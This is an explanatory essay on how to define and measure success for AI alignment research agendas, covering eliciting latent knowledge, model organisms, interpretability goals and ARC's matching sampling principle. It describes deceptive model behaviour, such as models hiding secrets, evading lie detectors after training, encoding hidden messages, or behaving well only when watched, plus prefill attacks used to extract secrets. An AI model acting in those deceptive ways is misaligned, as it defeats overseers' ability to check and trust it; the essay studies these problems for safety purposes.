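# Defining success for an AI alignment research agenda

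## What a research agenda is and what a success condition must state

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, even when those systems become more capable than the people supervising them. Researchers divide the work into research agendas, which are sustained programmes with a shared method and a stated route to making AI systems safe. People who run or fund an agenda sometimes give it a probability of success, such as 10%. That number is meaningful only if it comes with a success condition, which is a statement of what must be true of which systems, by when and in whose judgement, for the agenda to have succeeded.

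The alignment problem arises because developers train language models rather than program their behaviour as they would a video game's. Training produces billions of numbers whose workings nobody can yet explain in detail. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, likens the process to growing a plant. It could leave a model with goals that nobody chose. A capable system with almost any goal also has some reason to seek power, since power is useful for so many things. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out that argument in six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

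### What it would mean to solve the problem

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith doubts the common assumption that everyone knows what "solving" alignment means, and he builds a definition from two goals. The first, Safety, is that humanity avoids a loss of control, in which AI systems deceive people, resist shutdown or grab resources against the intentions of their users and designers, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet. The second, Benefits, is access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do, where "superintelligent" means far better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task. But pursuing Benefits can lead to a failure of Safety.

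On this definition, people solve the alignment problem when they achieve both Safety and Benefits, build superintelligent AI agents, and can safely draw out those agents' main useful capabilities. Falling short of this counts as failure only if people lose control. People *avoid* the problem if they never build such agents, as was the case when Carlsmith wrote. They *handle* it if they build the agents and keep control, but can use them safely only for a few jobs, such as mathematical research, or under extreme restrictions. Carlsmith calls Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary.

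Carlsmith's definition requires less than the word "solve" suggests. The methods don't have to keep working on more powerful systems, the AI doesn't have to share human values in full, and the resulting safety doesn't have to last. A company could solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense and the world could still lose control days later, because a rogue system was already loose or a careless rival was close behind. That looks like a serious defect in a definition of success. Carlsmith replies that aligning a superintelligence and using it well are separate tasks, and that whoever has managed the first will have safe and very capable help with the rest. He also thinks people in the debate have been too attached to solving the whole future in advance.

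### One agenda among about seventy

Carlsmith's standard applies to the situation as a whole, not to any particular line of research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorted a year's output, some 800 links, into about 70 agendas. The reviewers grouped work that had similar methods or aims, or simply the same leaders and collaborators, and they admit that the boundaries are messy.

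When a research project ends, its team has run the experiment or proved the lemma, written it up, and can say whether it worked. An agenda outlasts its projects and depends on the claim that results of this kind will add up to safer AI, which no single project tests. Some agendas have people who could state that claim precisely. Arb Research's example of a coherent agenda is Anthropic's work on circuits, the chains of internal steps by which a model reaches an answer. By contrast, "iterative alignment", which means routinely adjusting models to produce better outputs, occupies more than 500 full-time staff across the industry by Arb's estimate. It has no leader, so it is hard to see who could state a success condition for it.

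Six attempts to define success come from more distinct agendas. Eliciting latent knowledge aims to get a model to report what it believes, even where people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is now pursuing the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that researchers with suitable advice about a network can use its structure to predict its behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Ambitious mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a network completely, so that people can read the algorithm it has learned. A more modest version uses the same tools to audit a model for hidden flaws. Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people alone. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* describes agent foundations as the theory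 of how intelligent agents should make decisions.

Any of these agendas could fail while the field succeeds, because another agenda works or because governments stop the AI race. An agenda can also succeed while the field fails, since it may address only some of the problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* matches agendas to a list of core difficulties. It matches 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or modification. The exact counts deserve little weight, because the matches are the reviewers' best guesses after about two hours on each agenda. Still, an agenda that fully solved the values problem could leave the shutdown problem unsolved. The outcome also depends on more than technical work. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* treats safety progress as one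 of three factors, along with society's ability to evaluate risks and its ability to restrain dangerous capabilities.

### Technical success, sufficiency and impact

Saying that a research agenda "worked" can mean three things. Technical success means that the researchers produced the result they set out to produce. Sufficiency means that the result would solve the safety problem it was meant to solve. Impact means that people adopt the result and this lowers the risk of catastrophe.

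Suppose a team catalogues every concept inside one particular model. This would be a remarkable technical success, since Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model when Amodei wrote, and he thought even a small one might hold a billion or more. But Amodei asks what anyone would do with such knowledge, and the technical success is not sufficient because the catalogue alone is no diagnosis. It would probably include a concept of deception, since the model was trained on many novels, but the team still could not tell from the entry whether the model will deceive its users. If the catalogue took two years and the company had long since replaced the model, it would also have no impact, because no developer would decide anything differently. Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change* explains that research can be accurate and on an important topic and still change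 little if nobody's actions depend on it.

A research tool can also lower risk without being sufficient on its own. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* is pessimistic about interpretability as the only reliable way to detect deception, but recommends it as part of a larger portfolio. Whether such a partial contribution counts as success depends on whether the agenda had to supply the whole argument for a system's safety or one layer of it.

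Adoption of a method does not guarantee that risk falls. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, points out that scalable oversight can catch misbehaviour but will probably also help developers produce better training data, and so more capable models. A method used at every company could therefore speed up the development it was supposed to make safe.

### The seven parts of a success condition

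Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, an earlier version of his essay, divides a safety goal for an AI system into six components: its capabilities, what it must not do, what people can get it to do, how competitive the method is, how sure anyone needs to be, and whether the method extends to stronger models. A success condition for an agenda needs a somewhat different list, with seven parts, because someone has to be able to determine whether the condition has been met.

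A success condition must specify the systems it covers, such as today's language models or superintelligent agents. It must also specify a property, such as honest answers or the absence of hidden goals, and the level required, since a tool that finds half of all hidden goals differs greatly from one that finds 99%.

Ngo separates work on how models behave on average from work on their worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and may show up mainly when a model expects to get away with it. He puts mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight in a "pessimistic" case between the two, and agent foundations under the worst case. A commenter on his essay objected that nobody has said what the average is taken over, and preferred to ask whether a method can tolerate any failures. Arb Research also sorts agendas by target case, but its cases describe how hard alignment turns out to be.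 In its optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is faithful and deception is difficult, while in its worst case power-seeking is widespread. A method might withstand every attack if alignment turns out to be easy, yet be useless if it turns out to be hard. A success condition should therefore state whether it covers a model's worst behaviour, the possibility that alignment is hard, or both.

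The fifth part is the acceptable *alignment tax*, the researchers' term for the extra time and resources needed to make a system safe. If the tax is heavy, a developer who accepts it may lose to one who doesn't, and the safe method then protects nobody. Carlsmith requires the tax to be low enough, given the actual competition, to prevent a loss of control. He does not require it to be so low that a careful developer can keep pace with even extremely reckless ones. That is reasonable, but it makes success depend on what rivals do as well as on the research.

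Someone must also judge whether the agenda has succeeded, but sources disagree about whether success requires that judgment. In Carlsmith's notes, success does not strictly require verification. If the system is in fact safe and useful, the problem is solved, whether or not anyone knows why. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team to align superintelligence, included in solving the problem the production of evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI's version is the usable one for a forecaster, since a success nobody knows about cannot settle a bet. Its weakness is that this community may never agree. Ngo describes deep disputes over which threats are likely, with the most pessimistic researchers regarding most existing work as useless or harmful.

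The last part is the deadline. Without one, a forecast can never come out false, because the agenda may always succeed later.

The sentence "interpretability will succeed" contains none of the seven. One person may take it to mean that auditors will soon find most of the flaws that colleagues have planted in a small research model, and think it nearly certain. Another may take it to mean that researchers will be able to certify a superintelligent system free of hidden goals even if it tries to conceal them, and think it close to hopeless. If both then say "50%", they are giving probabilities for different claims.

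Published goals do better, though to varying degrees. In April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The table lists it alongside OpenAI's goal.

| Part | Anthropic's goal, from Amodei | OpenAI's Superalignment goal |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | None named in the goal; elsewhere, state-of-the-art models | AI systems much smarter than humans |
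| Property | Detection of "model problems", elsewhere including lying and power-seeking | Following human intent |
| Level | "Reliably" and "most", without figures | Very high confidence, without a figure |
| Conditions | None | Methods must catch the worst flaws in deliberately misaligned models |
| Cost | None | None for the finished system; 20% of OpenAI's secured computing power for the research |
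| Judge | None | The machine learning and safety community |
| Deadline | 2027 | Four years, so July 2027 |

Anthropic's target date, "by 2027", is ambiguous. As of October 2026, it leaves three months if it means the start of 2027, or fifteen if it means the end. OpenAI's date is clear, but the team responsible for meeting it no longer exists, and Arb Research found no named successor.

The level can take one of three forms. Under a binary definition, the agenda either succeeds or fails, as with proving a theorem. Under a graded definition, success is a quantity, and more is better, but no set value counts as enough. Under a threshold definition, success is also a quantity, but somebody fixes in advance the value that counts as enough. Amodei uses both the graded and threshold forms in one essay. He writes that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, since every advance helps, and then sets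 a goal that uses the word "most", which is a threshold without a number.

### Measuring success before the real systems exist

Nobody can test a method on a superintelligence today, so researchers use proxy tasks. These are measurable tasks on present models, chosen because progress on them should indicate progress on the real goal. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* describes an approach in which researchers give up on complete reverse-engineering and, as a matter of principle, get their feedback from proxy tasks instead.

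A constant danger is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The law is usually shortened to "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure". Suppose a model tells 100 lies during a test and a lie detector catches 95. The developers penalise every answer that the detector flags and train the model again. The model may become honest, or it may shift towards the kind of lie that the detector missed. In both cases the next test would find almost no lies, even though in the second case the model lies as much as before. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, in a 2025 paper included in Arb Research's list, report that training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion.

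Goodhart's law applies even when no model is deceptive. If a hundred teams test methods on one benchmark and everyone adopts the top scorer, they are selecting partly for how well that method happens to fit the benchmark's quirks.

Researchers also usually do not know the right answer. If an audit of an ordinary model finds no hidden goal, there may have been none, or the audit may have missed it. To get around this, researchers deliberately train models to have a known flaw, so that they can score the methods for finding it. These models are called model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which a "red team" gave a model a flaw and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. OpenAI also planned to test its whole set of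 alignment methods on deliberately misaligned models.

Such a score is useful only to the extent that the planted flaw resembles a natural one. A tendency that researchers instill through brief extra training may leave clearer traces than one that developed over the whole of a model's training, and a model organism with an obvious flaw gives little evidence about a model that hides its flaws well. Varying the flaws and the ways of planting them helps. But if researchers keep adjusting their tools until they do well on a fixed set of organisms, Goodhart's law applies again, because doing well on those organisms has become the target.

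## Eliciting latent knowledge and the worst-case standard

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) has an unusually demanding success condition. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the ARC report that set out the problem, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) accept a training method as a solution only if nobody can describe a plausible case in which it fails.

### The vault and the reporter

The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI operates its machinery, and the owner watches through a camera but cannot follow what the machinery is doing. The AI's central component is a network called the predictor, which estimates what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The AI searches through many sequences, scores each predicted video by how good it would look to a person, and carries out the sequence with the best score.

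A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera looks as good as a plan that protects the diamond. Extra cameras would help for a while, but ARC does not want safety to depend on an arms race between owners and their own security systems. It focuses instead on the predictor, which must in some sense represent the tampering to work out what a tampered camera will show. This is the predictor's latent knowledge. If the owner could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still in the room and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

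The answers would come from a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and responds to questions in ordinary language. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer, such as clumsy thefts that anyone would notice. But two different reporters would answer perfectly in those cases. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only for thefts that no person could detect, where the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. Since nobody can label those cases, the training data do not favour the translator. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the data favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

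### The builder-breaker game

To find a method that reliably produces the translator, ARC's researchers play a game with two roles, a builder and a breaker. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works inside.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that world.
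4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible or inconsistent, and may ask for more detail.

Whoever loses the argument has to try again, the breaker with another world or the builder with another strategy. ARC hopes to end up with either a strategy that nobody can break or a case that defeats every strategy and makes the researchers doubt that a solution exists.

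One of the report's proposals is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the wrong answer, while the translator gets the right one, so training favors the translator.

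In the breaker's test world, the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, diagrams of linked facts in which the probability of each fact depends on the facts that feed into it. The two diagrams contain different facts. The breaker then describes a reporter that uses the human diagram more thoroughly than any human would. It checks for all hundred flaws, finds number 9 and matches the operator's label. It goes wrong only when the predictor itself has missed the trick, and the translator goes wrong in those cases too, so training no longer favors the translator.

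Later, the vault's AI finds an attack using a fact about transistors that no human knows. That fact is missing from the human diagram, so the bad reporter finds nothing wrong and reports that the diamond is safe. The breaker wins the round because the bad reporter missed a theft that the translator would have reported.

The builder can try again with AI assistants that teach the operator the missing physics. The breaker's next counterexample is that a network might learn such facts from data with far less computation than it would take to explain them to a person. ARC limits the alignment tax by requiring a solution to use only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system would.

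### Why ARC chose the worst case

Under these rules, a strategy must work in the breaker's world, however unlikely that world is. ARC sets this standard mainly because it fears that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, once systems can outwit their supervisors. Researchers might get little warning and have little time to find another method.

The worst-case standard is also practical, because researchers can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and they can study failures that present models are too weak to exhibit. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method for the worst case might be easier to find than one that works in practice, because they can test ideas on very simple examples. They also expect some benefit if the search fails, since developers would learn where the best strategies break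 and what to watch for.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) never claimed that the worst case was likely. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its call for outside entries, acknowledges that such failures "may or may not come up in practice".

### Testing the standard

Someone has to decide whether a counterexample is plausible. In the report, the same three people play both builder and breaker, and the burden of proof falls on the builder. When the builder asks whether humans could learn some fact by a particular route, the breaker may keep answering "no", and the builder must find a contradiction in those answers.

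The Bayes net is a good test of this arrangement because Christiano and colleagues agree that any real network will be messier. But they argue that a real network might still reason this way some of the time, and that it would be strange for a method to work on real networks yet fail on such a simple one. On this argument, failure in the simple case suggests that the builder has no principled reason to expect success elsewhere. That seems a sound reason to keep looking, but the failure is much weaker evidence that the method would fail on any network somebody will actually build.

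Passing is harder to interpret, because a strategy passes when researchers cannot think of a counterexample "despite trying hard". The result depends on how inventive they are, and a better idea could later reverse it. Cryptographers trust many ciphers on similar grounds, because experts have tried to break them and failed. But those experts can run their attacks on the actual cipher, whereas the breaker's network exists only as a description.

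ARC claims only that a strategy that passes would be ready for practical tests. The report covers only part of the problem, even in theory. It mostly assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that the predictor works by inference in a probabilistic model. ARC could not say whether matching such a model to human concepts was 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. A winning strategy would be a technical success for the agenda, but whether it was sufficient would still be unknown.

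Another problem is defining what a model "knows". In the report's more formal statement, the modified system must run about as fast as the original, do its original job about as well, and never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs of it. The question should be about a concrete fact, the model should be able to use the relevant words as people do, and some feature of its computation should track the fact and thereby improve its predictions.

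A diamond swapped for a fake meets all of these conditions. The report contrasts this with a case where people who think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, question an AI that knows about viruses. If they ask whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill, there is no clear right answer, so ARC would not count a strange reply as a failure. For doubtful cases, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

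*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that its vague definition of what a model knows does little harm for now, because every existing proposal fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. This is right when the aim is to reject proposals. But a proposal that survived all the clear cases would leave only the disputed ones, so the definition would be weakest when somebody wanted to claim success. The paper acknowledges this and says that getting that far would be significant progress.

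In the report, Paul Christiano also gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The first estimate is about whether a solution exists, so ARC could search for decades without finding one and still not disprove it. The second has a deadline, but ARC would have to judge whether it was met, because "major progress" means whatever qualitatively changes ARC's picture of the problem.

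### The 2022 prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to take the builder's role. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

This money was for proposals that the judges thought overcame every counterexample ARC had listed so far, not for a solution to ELK. ARC could then look for a new counterexample. It found one for each of the prize-winning strategies it described, so ELK remained unsolved in the worst case.

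Sam Marks, for example, won a prize for a proposal to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has changed only a little. ARC illustrates the idea with a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera, moving faster on each attempt. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, so no viewer could notice. The translator's answers hardly change between that attempt and the one before, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a set of sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the network's internal state but greatly changes what the sentence describes, so an honest translator's answers would jump too.

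The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its phrasing. ARC thought this trick would almost always be available, and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that the trick defeated. Other entrants blocked the trick, such as by allowing only a few possible answers. ARC could defeat those proposals only by supposing that a reporter could hide its code in the choice of which false but consistent story to tell. It called this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption" and awarded those proposals prizes.

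The contest judges graded counterexamples by how much bad luck each one required, although under the worst-case standard a counterexample counts however unlikely it is. They probably had to, since nobody would have won a prize if only full solutions had qualified. They also admitted to making many fuzzy judgment calls and to applying slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

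Most entrants explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the judges had not expected so much overlap. This suggests that ARC had considered the obvious approaches, though the entrants were hardly independent, since they had all just read the same report. ARC has since made the matching sampling principle central to its technical work, as it describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

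### Scoring elicitation on real networks

Other researchers test ELK methods by training a model organism that holds a piece of knowledge but does not report it, then counting how often a method recovers that knowledge. Success is then a score on an actual network, so researchers don't have to argue about whether the network is plausible.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition set, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers then trained probes using only easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt. Probes are simple classifiers that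 take a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, as input. The hardest test used hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt, where the model's own output was wrong.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, closing about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed 89% of the gap.

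These are averages, and a breaker would look at the weakest result. The same method closed 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions. On two other sets, the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the percentages there mean little. The way the researchers planted the quirk also mattered, since the best method's average fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of making a small adjustment.

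The experiment shows that a simple probe can read the truth from a model's activations even when the model outputs a falsehood. The probes could have followed Bob's answers instead, and in later layers they sometimes did. But the experiment cannot distinguish between ARC's two reporters. The researchers had to score the probes on questions whose answers people already know, and on those questions a probe that had found "what a well-informed person would say" would do as well as one that had found the truth.

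Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without working out the right ones. They recorded the pattern of activations on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The technique is called mechanistic anomaly detection, after an idea from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for noticing when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. According to the ARC essay, nobody has turned that idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, so the result is evidence that the detector works but not progress towards a proof.

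Bob's models give wrong answers, whereas *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they know it. A "Taboo" model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, but will not reveal the instruction. A third tailors its advice to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers ran an auditing game in which a smaller language model had to guess the secret, and measured how much each elicitation technique improved its guesses.

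The best techniques needed no access to the model's internals. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish the sentence. Prefill attacks exposed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, though random guessing would get the gender right half the time. On the Taboo model, almost every technique failed when the auditor asked for the secret directly. Fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word, and the attacks did noticeably better when the auditor asked for it in another language.

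Tools that read the model's internals also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, which leaves nothing for the tools to find. This matters less for ARC's problem, because the vault's predictor has to use its knowledge of the tampering to predict the video.

In an earlier draft, the internal tools looked much better on Taboo. The researchers had fine-tuned that model on a narrow set of conversations about its secret, which biased its activations towards the secret word. They later mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat to remove the effect. The planted flaw had left clearer traces than a natural one might, which made the tools seem more effective than they were. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also reported success on a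 Taboo model with both kinds of technique, but called it a proof of concept.

A high score on these models would show that an auditor can recover a fact the model is hiding, provided people already have a word for it, as they do for "gold". None of the three secrets resembles ARC's hardest cases, in which the predictor's concepts do not match human ones.

Two projects try to make the test models more demanding. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models whose developers made them avoid certain topics, so the researchers did not have to plant the flaw themselves. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sets two requirements for models that hide what they can do. They must keep withholding the knowledge when a team tries to extract it, because a method that works only on a model that barely resists has proved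 little. They must also still have the knowledge, because otherwise a good method will look bad for failing to find it. It is hard to meet both requirements, because the better a model resists extraction, the harder it is to show that it still has the knowledge.

The researchers hardened their model in stages, first against clever prompts and then against further training. It even withstood retraining on pirate-style text, which they had not prepared it for. In effect they were playing the breaker, but they had to build a network that defeats the method, not just describe one. Nobody can dismiss such a counterexample as implausible, but it can be no more capable than the models people can train today.

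## ARC's matching sampling principle

Suppose a program reads an AI model's output and classes it as catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, so all three hold for one in 10¹⁸. Without knowing this structure, a developer would have to try about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe. A developer who does know it can estimate each condition's probability from about a million inputs and multiply the results, which gives 10⁻¹⁸ from about three million samples. The estimate would be rough, because each condition would turn up only about once in its million inputs, but ten times as many samples would make it more precise.

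The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out the goal that now guides ARC's work. ARC already wanted to predict what a network does by analysing its structure, but by its own account it had no benchmark for deciding when a prediction was good enough. ELK was also hard to make concrete. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says that ELK made philosophical sense but that experiments on current models were hard to imagine. In 2025 ARC chose random sampling as the specific method to compete with.

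In the application ARC has in mind, developers would build a catastrophe detector, perhaps from several copies of a strong language model that investigate each output. They would then search for inputs that set the detector off and train the model to set it off less often. To do this, they need to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, which they cannot do by sampling when catastrophes are very rare.

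### Stating the principle

ARC's standard is the matching sampling principle (MSP), a conjecture about estimating a network's average output. The first version needs seven symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | An architecture, the fixed design of a network |
| θ | The network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts |
| μ | The network's true average output over random inputs |
| σ² | The variance of the output, which measures how much it differs from input to input |
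| π | An explanation of the network's structure, which the estimator receives as advice |
| G | The estimator, an algorithm that reads θ and π and returns a guess at μ |
| ε | The tolerance; a smaller ε demands a better guess and allows more time |

The conjecture is that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every choice of θ has an explanation π of roughly the same length as θ or shorter, such that for every ε:

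1. G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. [G(θ, π, ε) − μ]² ≤ ε²σ².
3. G is mechanistic.

The time limit and the inequality both come from sampling. Averaging the outputs on N random inputs gives an expected squared error of σ²/N, which is ε²σ² when N is 1/ε². If ε is 0.01, for example, sampling takes 10,000 runs. G has to be at least as accurate in about the same time.

People do not need to understand π. ARC expects the structure of most networks to be too complex for people to understand, and imagines an explanation in a formal language that could be as long and unreadable as the network. ARC wants a complete understanding that an algorithm can use, whereas most interpretability research aims for a partial one that people can follow.

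### What "mechanistic" rules out

The principle would be trivial if it didn't require the estimator to be mechanistic, because sampling matches sampling. The conjecture therefore depends on what "mechanistic" means, and ARC has no formal definition of it. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the answer from the network's structure, while a sampler generalises from examples.

ARC illustrates the difference with a network that has 2ⁿ possible inputs. A quick analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but G tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero, because it has no structural reason to treat the other inputs like those hundred. If the network does output 1 on every input, this estimate is badly wrong. ARC replies that there must then be a short explanation of why, and that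 π should supply it.

In a later essay, ARC reduces this to the rule that a mechanistic estimator may never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. The rule applies to parts of the network as well as to the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred samples, the estimator may not assume that they always do. ARC worries about a model that behaves well whenever people are likely to be looking, because the examined cases would then be a biased guide to the rest. An estimator may still choose at random which inputs to examine, provided it draws no conclusion about the ones it skipped.

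The summary of an ARC researcher's talk, *Low probability estimation*, describes the MSP as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. It can hardly serve as one while its own term "mechanistic" is informal. ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research. That is probably true, but it leaves ARC to judge its own success.

### The loophole and its repair

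ARC itself points out a worse problem with the first version. The explanation π can contain the number μ, so that G only has to copy it out. This would satisfy the inequality without describing any of the network's structure.

ARC's repair gives the network a second input, c, called the context. In a game-playing network, c might be a position on the board and x the random choices that follow. G must now estimate the average output for a context that somebody picks at random after π is fixed. In general there are far too many contexts for π to list all the answers, so it has to contain something more useful. If μ(c) and σ²(c) are the mean and variance of the output in context c, the new inequality is:

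average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of σ²(c)

ARC does not require accuracy in every context, because a context could be a complicated computer program, and π, written in advance, could not explain every possible program. But the principle covers all parameters θ, including any that an adversary might choose, so ARC has kept part of the worst-case standard it used for ELK.

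The repaired version still asserts only that a good explanation exists. Since developers would also have to find it, ARC has a "train and explain" version that adds two algorithms. The training algorithm T turns a string of random bits s into parameters θ. The explaining algorithm E receives the same bits and produces the explanation π, taking at most about as long as T. In practice, E would follow the training run and add to the explanation as the network acquires structure. The accuracy requirement then averages over training runs as well as contexts. If explaining a network took exactly as long as training it, the alignment tax would be 100%, which ARC considers small compared with avoiding catastrophe.

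G also has to accept π without verifying it. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. E can detect this, but it has no short proof of it to give G. ARC accepts this because the accuracy guarantee covers E and G together, so an explainer that led its estimator to inaccurate estimates would not meet the guarantee.

### Why a draw, and whether a draw is enough

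ARC defends the principle by arguing that a surprising average must have a cause. For example, a circuit of simple logic gates with 100 input bits might have an average output of 0.49 when a naive calculation gives 0.5. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. The cause may be that several gates reuse the same inputs and so tend to agree. If so, π can describe this and G can correct for it without running the circuit.

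Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no particular reason. G then has to go through the combinations. If it has time to check only 512, its squared error will be slightly lower than a sampler's but of the same order. Because of cases like this, the principle requires only that G match sampling, not beat it.

Matching sampling is not much use against rare catastrophes, though. For the earlier catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹⁸, a budget of a million samples makes ε² equal to 10⁻⁶. The variance is about 10⁻¹⁸, so the inequality permits a squared error of about 10⁻²⁴. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of only 10⁻³⁶, so at that budget the MSP accepts it even though it ignores the event developers care about.

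ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network, however unstructured, would do far better on trained networks, which have plenty of structure to exploit. The three conditions at the start of this section show how that could happen. But this conjecture goes beyond the MSP, so even if someone proved the MSP, the resulting estimator might not help with catastrophes.

### AlgZoo and the price of an explanation

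The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, compared with the billions in a language model. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. For ARC, explaining one of these networks means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

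The simplest of the three networks has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to pick the smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The network gives each position a score, and its choice depends on the difference between the scores. If the inputs x₀ and x₁ are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the plane divides into six wedges, and within each wedge the difference is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four wedges, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be nearly equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). This small mismatch slightly tilts the network's dividing line, and the sliver between that line and the correct one covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000.

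This took a handful of calculations, where sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. ARC also asks whether the explanation is complete, and for that it uses *surprise accounting*, which measures coincidence in bits. A fact that could equally well have gone either way costs one bit. ARC adds up the surprising facts that the explanation relies on and whatever is still surprising once the explanation is known. For the 10-parameter network the bill is:

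| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them exceed 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger, in 4 wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹, in 2 wedges | about 22 |
| Total | about 40 |

The calculation is practically exact, so it leaves almost no surprise unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood when the bits in the explanation plus the bits of surprise it leaves total no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. If training in effect picked one candidate out of 2⁴⁰, it used 40 bits, and a 40-bit explanation leaves no coincidence unexplained.

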